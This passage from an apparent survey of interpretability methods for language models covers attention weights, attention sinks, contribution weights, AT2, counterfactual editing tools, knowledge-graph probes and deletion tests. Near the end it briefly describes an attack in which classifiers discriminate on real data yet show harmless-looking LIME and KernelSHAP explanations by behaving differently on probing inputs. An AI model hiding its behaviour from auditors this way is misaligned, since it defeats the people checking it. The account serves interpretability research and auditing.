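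Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. The network reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens in the dataset, to one number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

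They proposed four tests of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that gave every word the same weight. On diabetes records, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.706 instead of 0.775. On one news dataset it was 0.960 instead of 0.964, so attention was hardly needed there and changing the weights could reveal little.
- **Random seeds.** They retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the alternative weights for those patients less striking.
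- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete model to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it classified the texts.

The table shows the F1 scores from the last test.

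| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of them. This suggests that trained attention isn't arbitrary and tends to pick out words that carry information about the label. It doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model depends on whether people want plausible or faithful explanations, and they urged caution for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation.

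*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect. They extract a component they call efficient attention and report that it has a causal role in tasks that depend on context. If they are right, their result supports using a processed version of the weights as an explanation, but the raw map that most visualization tools display could still mislead.

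### Why the first token lights up

A more visible problem with raw maps in current models is that many heads give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Such a token is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can also act as sinks. In BERT, the sinks are usually the special markers that the software adds at the start of a text and between its parts.

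A common explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. During training, the model learns to send the surplus attention to a token where it does little harm.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first-token sink in the smallest GPT-2 model depends on the token's position and hardly at all on its meaning. They used 300 40-token passages of prose, mathematics and code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position an average weight of 0.56. Erasing the first token's identity left this weight unchanged, but replacing its position signal with that of the second token reduced it to 0.02.

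For the last token in such a passage, a weight of 0.56 on the first position leaves 0.44 for the other 39, an average of about 0.011 each. If the darkest shade stands for 0.56, the rest of the text looks almost blank. Hiding the first token and rescaling the colours makes the map readable but doesn't always remove the problem, because some models, such as Qwen3-8B, have several sinks. A few architectures have little or no sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models form sinks without the parts that cause them in GPT-2, so a correction designed for one model may fail on another.

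### Contribution weights

A token can receive a lot of attention and still add little to a head's output if its value vector is small. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, propose a measure that takes the values into account:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

Here ṽⱼ is token j's projected value vector and oᵢ is the output. The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to that of the output, and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Contribution weights add up to 1, but individual weights can be negative.

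Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.8 and token B a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (2, 1). The output is

o = 0.8 × (0.1, 0) + 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.48, 0.2)

and its length is 0.52. The contribution weights are then:

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.923 | 0.142 |
| B | 0.2 | 4.300 | 0.998 | 0.858 |

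Token A receives 80% of the attention but supplies about 14% of the output. If A's value vector were (−0.1, 0) instead, its contribution would oppose B's. The contributions would be about −0.18 for A and 1.18 for B, but the attention map would be the same.

Attention sinks in real models resemble token A. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the first token received 63% of the attention on average but supplied 24% of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report a wider gap for Llama-3.1-8B, 71% against 14%. Their table gives identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, however, so one row may be a copying error. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contributions, and multiplying the weights by the cosine raised this to 83%.

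To test contribution weights, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in each head of four models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). They then removed the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens by setting their value vectors to zero in every layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a ranking is good, perplexity should rise a lot when the top tokens are removed (comprehensiveness) and only a little when the bottom ones are (sufficiency). On a set of maths problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention on both counts, for every model and at every removal rate. They also did better than two measures that multiply attention by the length of the value vector but ignore its direction, though raw attention did worst overall.

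The main test, however, did not allow sinks to be removed. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed it, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights did more gradual damage. The test counts more damage as a better ranking, so raw attention would have scored better in this comparison. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks carry no meaning and that including them obscures which content matters. This is reasonable for a display meant to highlight relevant words, but it limits the result to how well the measure ranks those words.

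Attention sinks still affect the model's predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, and shrinking it towards zero steadily raised perplexity. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the sink cancels out small contributions from many barely relevant tokens. A token can therefore be essential to the model's operation without helping to explain a particular answer.

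Contribution weights still describe only one head or one layer at a time. A token that supplies most of a head's output may have no effect on the answer if later layers don't use that output.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, address this problem by measuring which heads' attention predicts the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a passage s by

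score(s) = Σ θₗₕ × Aₗₕ(s)

where the sum runs over every layer l and head h. Aₗₕ(s) is the total attention that the head gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If every coefficient were the same, this would amount to averaging all the heads.

AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding a random subset of the tokens (half of them on average) and recording the probability of the original answer each time. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens tracked these probabilities as closely as possible. This training takes about 64,000 model runs but is done only once per model. Explaining a new answer then requires no ablations.

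One of their examples uses a report on an American football game and asks for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. The model answered 21 yards, then added a sentence listing all three of his field goals, at 27, 21 and 25 yards. As the model wrote that second sentence, one head in layer 19 attended to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to unrelated parts. AT2 gave its highest coefficient to a head that attended to relevant tokens, but the average over all heads gave its top score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

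To measure accuracy, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring passages or tokens and recorded how much the answer's probability fell. They also hid random parts of the input and checked whether the scores predicted the effects. They mainly compared AT2 with direct ablation, which fits a separate linear model to 32 to 256 ablations of each new example. AT2 performed about as well as direct ablation on questions and summaries with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and at tracing a reasoning model's answers to its intermediate reasoning. It consistently beat gradients and average attention. Average attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so its reliability on one model may not carry over to another.

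AT2 scored an answer in less than half the time of one model run, while direct ablation needed at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. After roughly 2,000 explanations, AT2 therefore saves as many model runs as the 64,000 used to train it. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the specific task, so users may not need to repeat the training for each new task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard less important passages before asking the model a question again. On questions that require combining two documents, this improved the answers more than using 32 direct ablations to choose which passages to discard.

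AT2 adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent passages whose effects depend on each other. In the earlier example with two egg warnings, a linear model fitted to random ablations gives each warning a score of 2. It correctly predicts that removing both lowers the logit by 4, but it also predicts that removing one lowers it by 2, when the true drop is zero. Direct ablation with a linear model has the same weakness, so agreement between the two methods does not rule out this error.

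Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that attention helps produce the whole distribution over possible next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads will probably attend to evidence for both. The weights are the same whichever word the software picks, so AT2 is poorly suited to explaining why the model chose one word over another.

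AT2 also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an interface. Each new model needs its own coefficients. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far smaller than today's leading models.

Within those limits, calibrated attention is most useful for choosing which passages to test. A tool could score every passage in a long prompt with AT2, keep the top three, and run the model on all eight combinations of those passages being present or absent. These runs would show whether any of the three are redundant or affect the output only in combination, which neither an attention map nor a list of scores can reveal.

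## How counterfactual and knowledge-graph tools work

A counterfactual explanation is a small, fluent edit to a prompt that changes the model's output. In the quiche example, changing "Can't eat eggs" to "Can't eat nuts" might turn a warning into a recommendation. The explanation consists of the edit and the two outputs, so anyone who can run the model can check it.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) defines contrastive edits for classifiers. An edit e to an input x explains why the model predicted f(x) rather than y′ if f(e(x)) = y′. The edit therefore depends on which alternative the user has in mind. In one example, the question is where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, and the answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" explains why the answer isn't "on the bed", and changing "clean" to "dirty" explains why it isn't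 "in the laundry hamper".

### What an edit can express

In the earlier example, two egg warnings (a and b) and a dislike of cream (c) determined the logit of "unsuitable":

f(a, b, c) = 4(a + b − ab) + c

Suppose the model gives this answer as long as f is at least 3. The table shows what happens when a tool removes each combination of statements.

| Warning a | Warning b | Logit with c | Logit without c | Answer |
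|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 5 | 4 | Unsuitable |
| Kept | Removed | 5 | 4 | Unsuitable |
| Removed | Kept | 5 | 4 | Unsuitable |
| Removed | Removed | 1 | 0 | Changes |

A list with one score per statement cannot show that the smallest edit that breaks the answer removes a and b together. The leave-one-out scores of (0, 0, 1) rank c (cream) first, although it never affects the answer. Shapley values of (2, 2, 1) rank the statements better, but subtracting the values for a and c from the original logit of 5 gives 2, which would break the answer. The actual logit after removing both is 4, and the answer stays the same.

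Three statements have only eight combinations, but 20 statements have more than a million. Tools therefore have to choose which edits to try.

### MiCE and Polyjuice

Most counterfactual tools propose edits to the input, discard those that don't read like normal text, run the model on the rest, judge whether the output changed, and display the results. The fluency check matters because broken grammar, rather than the missing information, may change the output. The early tools differed mainly in how they proposed edits.

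Ross and colleagues' tool, MiCE, uses a second language model, T5, as an editor. During training, MiCE hides the words with the largest gradients, and the editor learns to fill the gaps with text that fits a given label. To explain a prediction, MiCE hides part of the input, gives the editor the alternative label and runs the classifier on the new versions. It varies how much text it hides, up to 55%, to find the smallest amount that changes the prediction. If no version does, it keeps the three most promising ones and edits them again.

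For film reviews, MiCE changed nearly every prediction while altering 17% of the words on average. For multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded 91.5% of the time and altered 33% of the words. When it hid random words instead of those with large gradients, success on the reading questions fell to 80% and the share of altered words rose to 44%, so gradients helped to locate useful edits. The edits were still larger than "minimal" suggests. In a 230-word review, 17% is about 40 words, and a reader still has to work out which of them mattered.

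MiCE needs a classifier with fixed labels and accessible gradients, but Polyjuice, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model, needs neither. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) lists eight types of edit that Polyjuice can make, including negation, insertion, deletion and changes of quantity. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some outputs still contained placeholder words such as "BLANK", which is one reason tools need a fluency filter.

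*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice writes its edits without using the model under study. The tool uses that model only afterwards, to select the edits that change its prediction most. If the model depends on something Polyjuice rarely edits, the user won't find out. *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice was trained on existing pairs of original and edited sentences, which many tasks lack. Some newer tools have the model write its own counterfactuals, but they still need to test the edits on the model, because a model's predictions about what would change its answer are often wrong.

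### LLM Analyzer

LLM Analyzer works with any model that returns text. It removes or replaces grammatical parts of a sentence instead of having another model rewrite it. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the IEEE VIS visualization conference in November 2025.

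A parser first works out which words depend on which. A sentence usually survives the loss of an adjective but not of its subject. The tool joins words it cannot safely remove to the words they depend on, which leaves a small number of segments. Three rules determine which combinations of segments it can use:

- If it removes a segment, it also removes everything that depends on that segment.
- If it keeps a segment, it also keeps any dependents the segment needs.
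- If it keeps a conjunction such as "and", it keeps at least one of the parts that the conjunction joins.

One published example is a sentence about a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who sees a doctor because urinating causes a burning pain. The core of the sentence is "A woman presents". The tool can keep or remove the woman's age, "pregnant" and "at 22 weeks gestation" independently. "Upon urination" depends on "with burning", so the tool can keep both, keep only "with burning", or remove both. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 versions, including the original. These rules keep the text readable, but the tool therefore never tests "upon urination" without "burning".

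Users can merge segments to reduce the number of versions, or enter replacements, such as "38 weeks" for "22 weeks". A language model suggests some replacements that preserve the meaning and others that change it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the removal method on 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news. It produced about 46 versions per sentence, and an automatic checker found no new grammatical errors in 97.2% of them. The published samples include "You're losing money in than one way", so some ungrammatical text still reaches the model. Generating the versions took 0.7 seconds per sentence on a laptop. Polyjuice needed over an hour to produce a comparable number of versions because it kept generating duplicates.

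The user writes a rule, called an evaluator, to judge the answers. CONTAIN(Nitrofurantoin) checks whether an answer includes the name of that drug. ENTAIL uses a language model to check whether the answer implies a given statement. LLM Analyzer runs each version five times and records how often the answer passes, so an average sentence, which has 46 versions, requires 230 answers. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, there is a 19% chance that at most one of the five answers will pass, so an edit with no effect can seem to matter.

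The results appear in a table with one row per version and one column per segment. Each cell shows whether that version includes the segment. The column headers show attribution scores calculated with KernelSHAP, in red for segments that raise the pass rate and blue for those that lower it. Users can sort and filter the versions, read their full text, or group them by chosen segments. Grouping by the two egg warnings would produce the four rows of the table above and show that the warnings are redundant.

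Cheng and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imaginary trainee doctor who checks GPT-3.5's answer to an exam question about the pregnant woman with burning upon urination. The model correctly chooses nitrofurantoin, and "burning upon urination" has a large positive influence score. When the user groups the versions that contain both this phrase and "at 22 weeks gestation", the model usually answers correctly, but for 20 of them it is right less than half the time.

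The user then changes the stage of pregnancy to 38 weeks, when, according to the example, doctors should not prescribe the drug. The model recommends it less often, but in some versions still recommends it more than half the time. Attribution scores could have shown that the stage of pregnancy influenced the answer, but the replacement showed that the model did not always use this information correctly.

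In a user study, eight people analysed GPT-3.5's answer to a question that required combining three facts about an actor and a film. All completed the task, and one found that removing two apparently irrelevant segments made the answer wrong. On a five-point scale, they rated the tool's usefulness at 4.62 for exploring what-if questions and 4.38 for finding changes that alter the answer. They rated it lower for explaining why the model gave its answer (3.75) and for finding what would keep the answer the same (3.62). Two participants struggled to interpret the attribution scores.

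The study had no comparison tool and relied on participants' ratings and comments, so it can't show whether they understood the model better than they would have with coloured text. One of six researchers who also tried the system said that attribution scores are not enough for users to make decisions and that the concrete examples help. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators are much harder to write for open-ended answers than for multiple-choice questions.

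### How a counterfactual can mislead

A prompt can have several minimal edits that suggest different explanations. Suppose the answer in the egg example holds only while the logit f is at least 4.5. Removing c lowers f to 4, and removing both a and b lowers it to 1, so either edit changes the answer. Someone who sees only the first edit will think the answer depended on cream, while someone who sees only the second will think it depended on eggs. MiCE stops as soon as it finds an edit that works. A table of many edits, like LLM Analyzer's, is safer, but it can also leave out important combinations.

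A single edit can also change several things at once. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, a model reads a letter and predicts that Ann will travel to Linda's home by train. MiCE changes the meeting place from "the train station" to "your home on foot", and "Our town is small" to "Our house is small". The model now predicts "on foot", but the edit alone doesn't show whether the second change contributed. Changing "eggs" to "nuts" has a similar problem, because it removes one restriction and adds another. *AutoCAD* (2022) notes that manual rewrites can also introduce misleading patterns.

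A tool can check for unnecessary changes by undoing them one at a time. If it changes "house" back to "town" and the model still gives its new answer, that change was unnecessary. For an edit with five changes, this check needs only five more model runs.

A tool can also be wrong about whether the output changed. For a classifier, it only has to compare two labels, but written answers need interpretation. For example, the rule CONTAIN(unsuitable) would match "This dish is not unsuitable". Using a language model to compare the answers can catch errors like this, but it introduces others.

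*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models judge edits to news articles, film reviews and pairs of sentences. Five models wrote edits intended to change a text's correct label, such as turning a positive review into a negative one. Fifteen judge models then labelled the edited texts, and 90 people labelled a sample of them.

The judges whose results came closest to people's most often were from a different model family than the editor and had no special training on the task. Even the best judge's success rates for the edits differed from people's by an average of 23 percentage points. The errors went in both directions. When Qwen2.5-7B judged its own film-review edits, made with one of the two methods tested, it counted 86% as successful, while people counted 62%. For sentence pairs, it counted 56% and people counted 100%.

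People labelled only 45 edits for each combination of editor and dataset, so chance probably explains part of these gaps. But comparing totals can also hide errors, because a wrong "yes" cancels out a wrong "no". The study concerns changes in a text's correct label, while an explanation tool has to decide whether a model's answer changed. That may be easier or harder, so the 23-point figure does not apply directly to these tools. It is still a good reason to read a sample of the answers before trusting an automatic judge.

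### Probing a model's associations

Edits change the prompt, but an answer can also depend on facts that the prompt leaves out. For example, a model may know from its training that Quiche Lorraine contains eggs. Knowledge-graph tools are meant to show such facts, but they do so in very different ways. Some, including LinkQ and Graphionale, display facts or a rationale alongside an answer without measuring whether the model depended on them.

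Coscia and Endert (2024), in *KnowledgeVIS*, describe a tool that uses fill-in-the-blank sentences to find out what BERT-type models associate with a word. The user writes a template such as "The [subject] ate the _" and a list of subjects. KnowledgeVIS runs the model on each sentence and collects the most probable words for the blank. It groups words with related meanings and compares the sentences in three ways:

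- A heat map shows the probability of each word in each sentence.
- Parallel lists show which words the sentences share.
- A scatter plot places each word nearest the sentences in which it is most probable.

Each prediction in KnowledgeVIS can be read as a possible link, such as "wolf – eats – meat", but the tool doesn't draw a graph of entities and relations. One researcher who tried it found that the models predicted meat for both cows and wolves. Another varied the fruit in "An apple a day keeps the _ away". The models filled the blank with words such as "gospel" and "wine" for common Western fruits, and with "demons" and "plagues" for durian.

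Coscia and Endert also compared two models trained on scientific text, using sentences adapted from medical research questions. PubMedBERT associated "long" with "expensive" and "dangerous", and "short" with "safe" and "convenient", even when the researchers changed other phrases in the sentence. SciBERT's predictions depended more on the wording of the whole sentence. These comparisons are a form of counterfactual test, because the researchers changed one part of a prompt and observed the effect.

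The evaluation consisted of three worked examples and feedback from six researchers, one of whom warned that the scatter plot could draw attention to spurious correlations. The method also reveals little about any particular answer. A model that completes "Quiche Lorraine contains _" with "eggs" has learned the association but might not use it when recommending dishes. A wrong completion doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since a different wording might bring it out.

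### Editing a graph in the prompt

In *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) remove parts of a knowledge graph to see how a model's answer changes. Their graph covers bioinformatics software, including which files each program reads and produces. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on this material, then put a small graph into the prompt as text and compared the sequences of programs the model proposed before and after they edited the graph.

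Wang, Chen and Kabir's method chooses what to remove by giving every entity and link a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly to keep it. It adjusts these values to change the graph's meaning as much as possible with few removals. It estimates meaning from the words in the graph's text and does not run the language model during the search. The search therefore looks for edits that change the description, and whether they also change the model's answer is checked only afterwards. The published formula minimises the difference in meaning, which would favour edits that change little. This may be a sign error, since they report that the difference grew during the search.

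The one main case is a workflow for assembling RNA sequences. With the full graph, the model proposed Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop and Gffcompare. The edit removed several entities, including the last three of these programs, and the model then gave a very different list. The overlap between the two lists was 0.10, measured as the number of shared programs divided by the number of distinct programs across both lists. Removing the entities with the most attention instead gave an overlap of 0.14, so the advantage over this simple alternative was small.

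The result shows that the model used the graph in its prompt. Wang, Chen and Kabir suggest that fine-tuning had stored the graph's structure inside the model, but the result doesn't show this. Any model that picks program names from its prompt would give a different list if some of those names were removed. The model also proposed the same sequence from the full graph before and after fine-tuning.

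They also argue that attention weights failed to identify important programs, citing the removed programs' average weights of below 0.002. But a model that spread its attention evenly over a 600-token prompt would give each token about 0.0017, so a weight that small doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the program.

### Graphs built from model internals

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a graph from the model's own computations. This attribution graph shows how influence passes from input tokens to the output. Each node is a token at a particular layer, and each link shows that one node contributed to another.

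Dai and colleagues train transcoders to find the links. Transcoders are simpler components that imitate parts of the network and make their contributions easier to trace. GraphGhost starts from the final token of the answer and finds the earlier tokens that contributed to it. If the model wrote any of those tokens, GraphGhost traces them in the same way until it reaches the prompt. It then merges the results into one graph of the whole chain of reasoning. In an arithmetic example with the answer 14, the graph shows the model copying 30 and 28 from the question and links the digit "1" in the answer to the preceding equals sign.

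GraphGhost can also merge graphs from many examples to find nodes that recur. Dai and colleagues ranked these nodes with PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by their links, and muted them one at a time by setting their values to zero. The table shows how often, on average, this changed the output.

| Model | Ten highest-ranked nodes | Next ten |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% |
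| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% |

The ranking clearly separates more influential nodes from less influential ones in the smallest model, but hardly does so in the largest. The most influential nodes were mostly spaces. Muting a node affects every occurrence of its token at that layer, so some of the damage may reflect how common spaces are. Testing other equally common tokens would help settle this, but the table doesn't include that comparison.

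Individual cases are also hard to interpret. When Dai and colleagues muted "the" at layer 20, the model switched from English to Chinese partway through an answer. Muting the full stop at layer 25 corrected an arithmetic mistake. These nodes affect the output but, like attention sinks, may not be steps in the model's reasoning.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether GraphGhost could find the tokens needed for an answer. They kept only the tokens that the graph identified and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. GraphGhost did better than attention-based and random selection, especially on arithmetic. This result also depends on how well another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged whether two answers matched.

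GraphGhost took between half an hour and three hours per example on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. Dai and colleagues warn that tracing errors can add false links or miss real ones, and that readers should not treat the graphs as definitive explanations.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* describes a method that combines graphs with counterfactual edits. The method identifies concepts that people can understand and records how the target model interprets them in a set of texts. It then generates chains of counterfactuals to add data for a graph of how those concepts lead to the model's prediction.

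### What a graph adds

A graph can represent relations that coloured text cannot. Highlighting "Quiche Lorraine" and "Can't eat eggs" shows that both mattered, but a graph can connect them through the fact that the dish contains eggs. If the prompt never mentions the ingredients, no token states this fact, so an attribution tool can't score it.

An external graph may not match what the model has learned. The model might not have learned that quiche contains eggs, or it might have rejected the quiche because of a similar example earlier in the prompt. The graph would look just as convincing in either case. Deleting the fact from the graph is a weak test, even if the graph is part of the prompt, because the model may have learned the fact in training. An unchanged answer could mean that the fact was irrelevant or that the model relied on its training instead.

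Contradicting the fact is more informative. A tool could add "This Quiche Lorraine contains no eggs" to the prompt and run the model again. It could also try "This Quiche Lorraine contains no nuts" to check whether the model is reacting to the mere presence of an extra sentence. If only the sentence about eggs changes the answer, that is good evidence that the answer depended on the link in the graph.

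## What theory and deletion tests say about the scores

The mathematical guarantees of integrated gradients and Shapley values don't cover what the model would do with a slightly different prompt, which is usually what someone reading a coloured prompt wants to know.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores can fail completely at this task. The theorem covers methods with two of these guarantees, completeness (the scores add up to the change from the baseline) and linearity. It also requires a rich model class, meaning a family of models, such as neural networks, flexible enough to bend sharply near the input.

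Under these conditions, using the scores to infer how small changes in the input affect the output is no better than random guessing for some models.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose x measures how strongly a customer dislikes cream, from 0 to 1, and the baseline is x = 0. Two models compute the logit of "unsuitable":

model A: x²

model B: 3x − 2x²

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But the slope at x = 1 is 2 in model A and −1 in model B. A slightly weaker dislike of cream would therefore lower the logit in A and raise it in B, and the score doesn't show which way the logit would move.

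The difference between the models is 3x(1 − x), which is zero at both the baseline and the input. Adding this term to a much larger model would reduce the slope at x = 1 by 3 without changing any integrated gradients score or Shapley value. A linear regression can't contain such a term, which is why the theorem requires a rich model class.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for yes-or-no questions, such as whether increasing a feature raises the output. In the worst case, a rule based on the scores does no better than a coin toss, because the share of true "yes" cases it gets right and the share of true "no" cases it gets right add up to no more than 1.

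This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients fail on any particular trained language model. It also doesn't apply to methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, which is the slope in the example and so correctly describes the effect of small changes. The score of 1 is also correct as a comparison of the output with the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For example, a developer who wonders whether the model would recommend the quiche to someone who likes cream can change that line of the prompt and rerun the model.

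Two complete and linear methods could give identical scores and both fail, so the theorem doesn't prove that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof.

### When disagreement matters

Disagreement is nevertheless common. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, also from 2022, Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets of tables, news texts and images. They found that explanations of the same prediction often differed on which features mattered most and in what order. They also interviewed practitioners, many of whom settled such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. The study, which gave the problem its name, predates the wide use of chatbots.

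Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these comparisons mix up different questions. Their example is the function f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only x₂ changes between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct for their own baseline. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, the input (1, 0) never occurs, so it is debatable whether a method should test it.

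They conclude that disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input and a value function, which is the rule for what the output counts as when some features are absent. Their protocol for investigating a disagreement has four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units of text.
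2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger budget, such as more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the methods match on all these points and their scores still differ.

The protocol is sensible, but the principle behind it is too strict. In the example with two egg warnings and a dislike of cream, leave-one-out gives scores of (0, 0, 1), while Shapley values are (2, 2, 1). Both methods use the same target, baseline and value function, without approximation. They differ only in which combinations of statements they try, so the principle would attribute the disagreement to the methods. But if each statement had its own separate effect on the logit, both methods would give the same scores. Their disagreement is evidence that the statements interact, which a developer with a repetitive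 prompt needs to know.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Theory can't establish how well a method works on a trained model, so researchers run tests. In one minimal check, they replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend on what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey report that two older gradient methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed this check, and VISTA would fail it too because it computes its scores without using the model. Passing proves little, since a method's scores can depend on the weights and still rank the tokens badly.

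Deletion tests ask more of a method. They take the set R of tokens that a method ranks highest and compute two quantities:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

The target f is usually the probability of the model's original answer. If R contains what the output depended on, removing R should lower f a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only R should lower f very little, so low sufficiency is good.

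The egg example shows how the two can conflict. Its logit is 4(a + b − ab) + c, which equals 5 for the full prompt. The table breaks ties alphabetically.

| Ranking | Statements in R | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, top one | c | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley, top one | a | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, top two | c, a | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, top two | a, b | 4 | 1 |

When R contains one statement, leave-one-out does better on comprehensiveness and Shapley values do better on sufficiency, but both results reverse when R contains two. When the scores are averaged over the two cut-offs, Shapley values do better on both measures. A study that reports a single cut-off can therefore make either method look better, which is why many studies average over a range of cut-offs.

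Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ran a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced the embeddings of chosen tokens with zeros and recorded the probability of the correct next token, once without the top-ranked tokens and once with only those tokens. They then subtracted the first result from the second, so a higher score is better. Their own method, which passes the direction of the target token backwards through a simplified copy of the network, scored best on all three datasets.

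On questions about a passage, the new method scored 74.8, the average over all attention heads 72.4, integrated gradients 61.6, random selection 1.8 and plain gradients −3.3. The methods differed much less on film reviews. The model scored 84 when randomly ranked tokens were removed and 86 when only such tokens were kept, so its answer mostly stayed the same whichever words were missing. On this dataset, attention and integrated gradients had totals of 11 or 12, and the new method had 30.2.

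### Prompts with holes in them

The main objection to deletion tests is that damaging a prompt can itself change the output, which is also why counterfactual tools check for fluency. Deleting "can't" from "can't eat eggs" leaves the opposite instruction rather than just removing information. Sarpong and Commey cite research by Hooker and colleagues showing that such damage alone can account for an attribution method's apparent success.

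Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called RemOve And Retrain. It deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on the rest and checks how far accuracy falls compared with random deletion. Incomplete inputs then resemble the data the new model was trained on. However, the test needs a full training run for every method and every amount of deletion, which is infeasible for a large language model. It also measures what a different model can learn without those features. If a prompt states the same fact twice and the original model relied on the first statement, a retrained model could learn to use the second, and the first would look unimportant.

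Someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can exploit the same weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained classifiers that discriminated on realistic data but had harmless-looking explanations. LIME fits a simple linear model to the results of many small changes to the input. Like KernelSHAP, it queries a model with unrealistic combinations of features. The classifiers behaved differently on those combinations, so the explanations described behaviour that real users would never encounter.

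### Keeping the same amount of text

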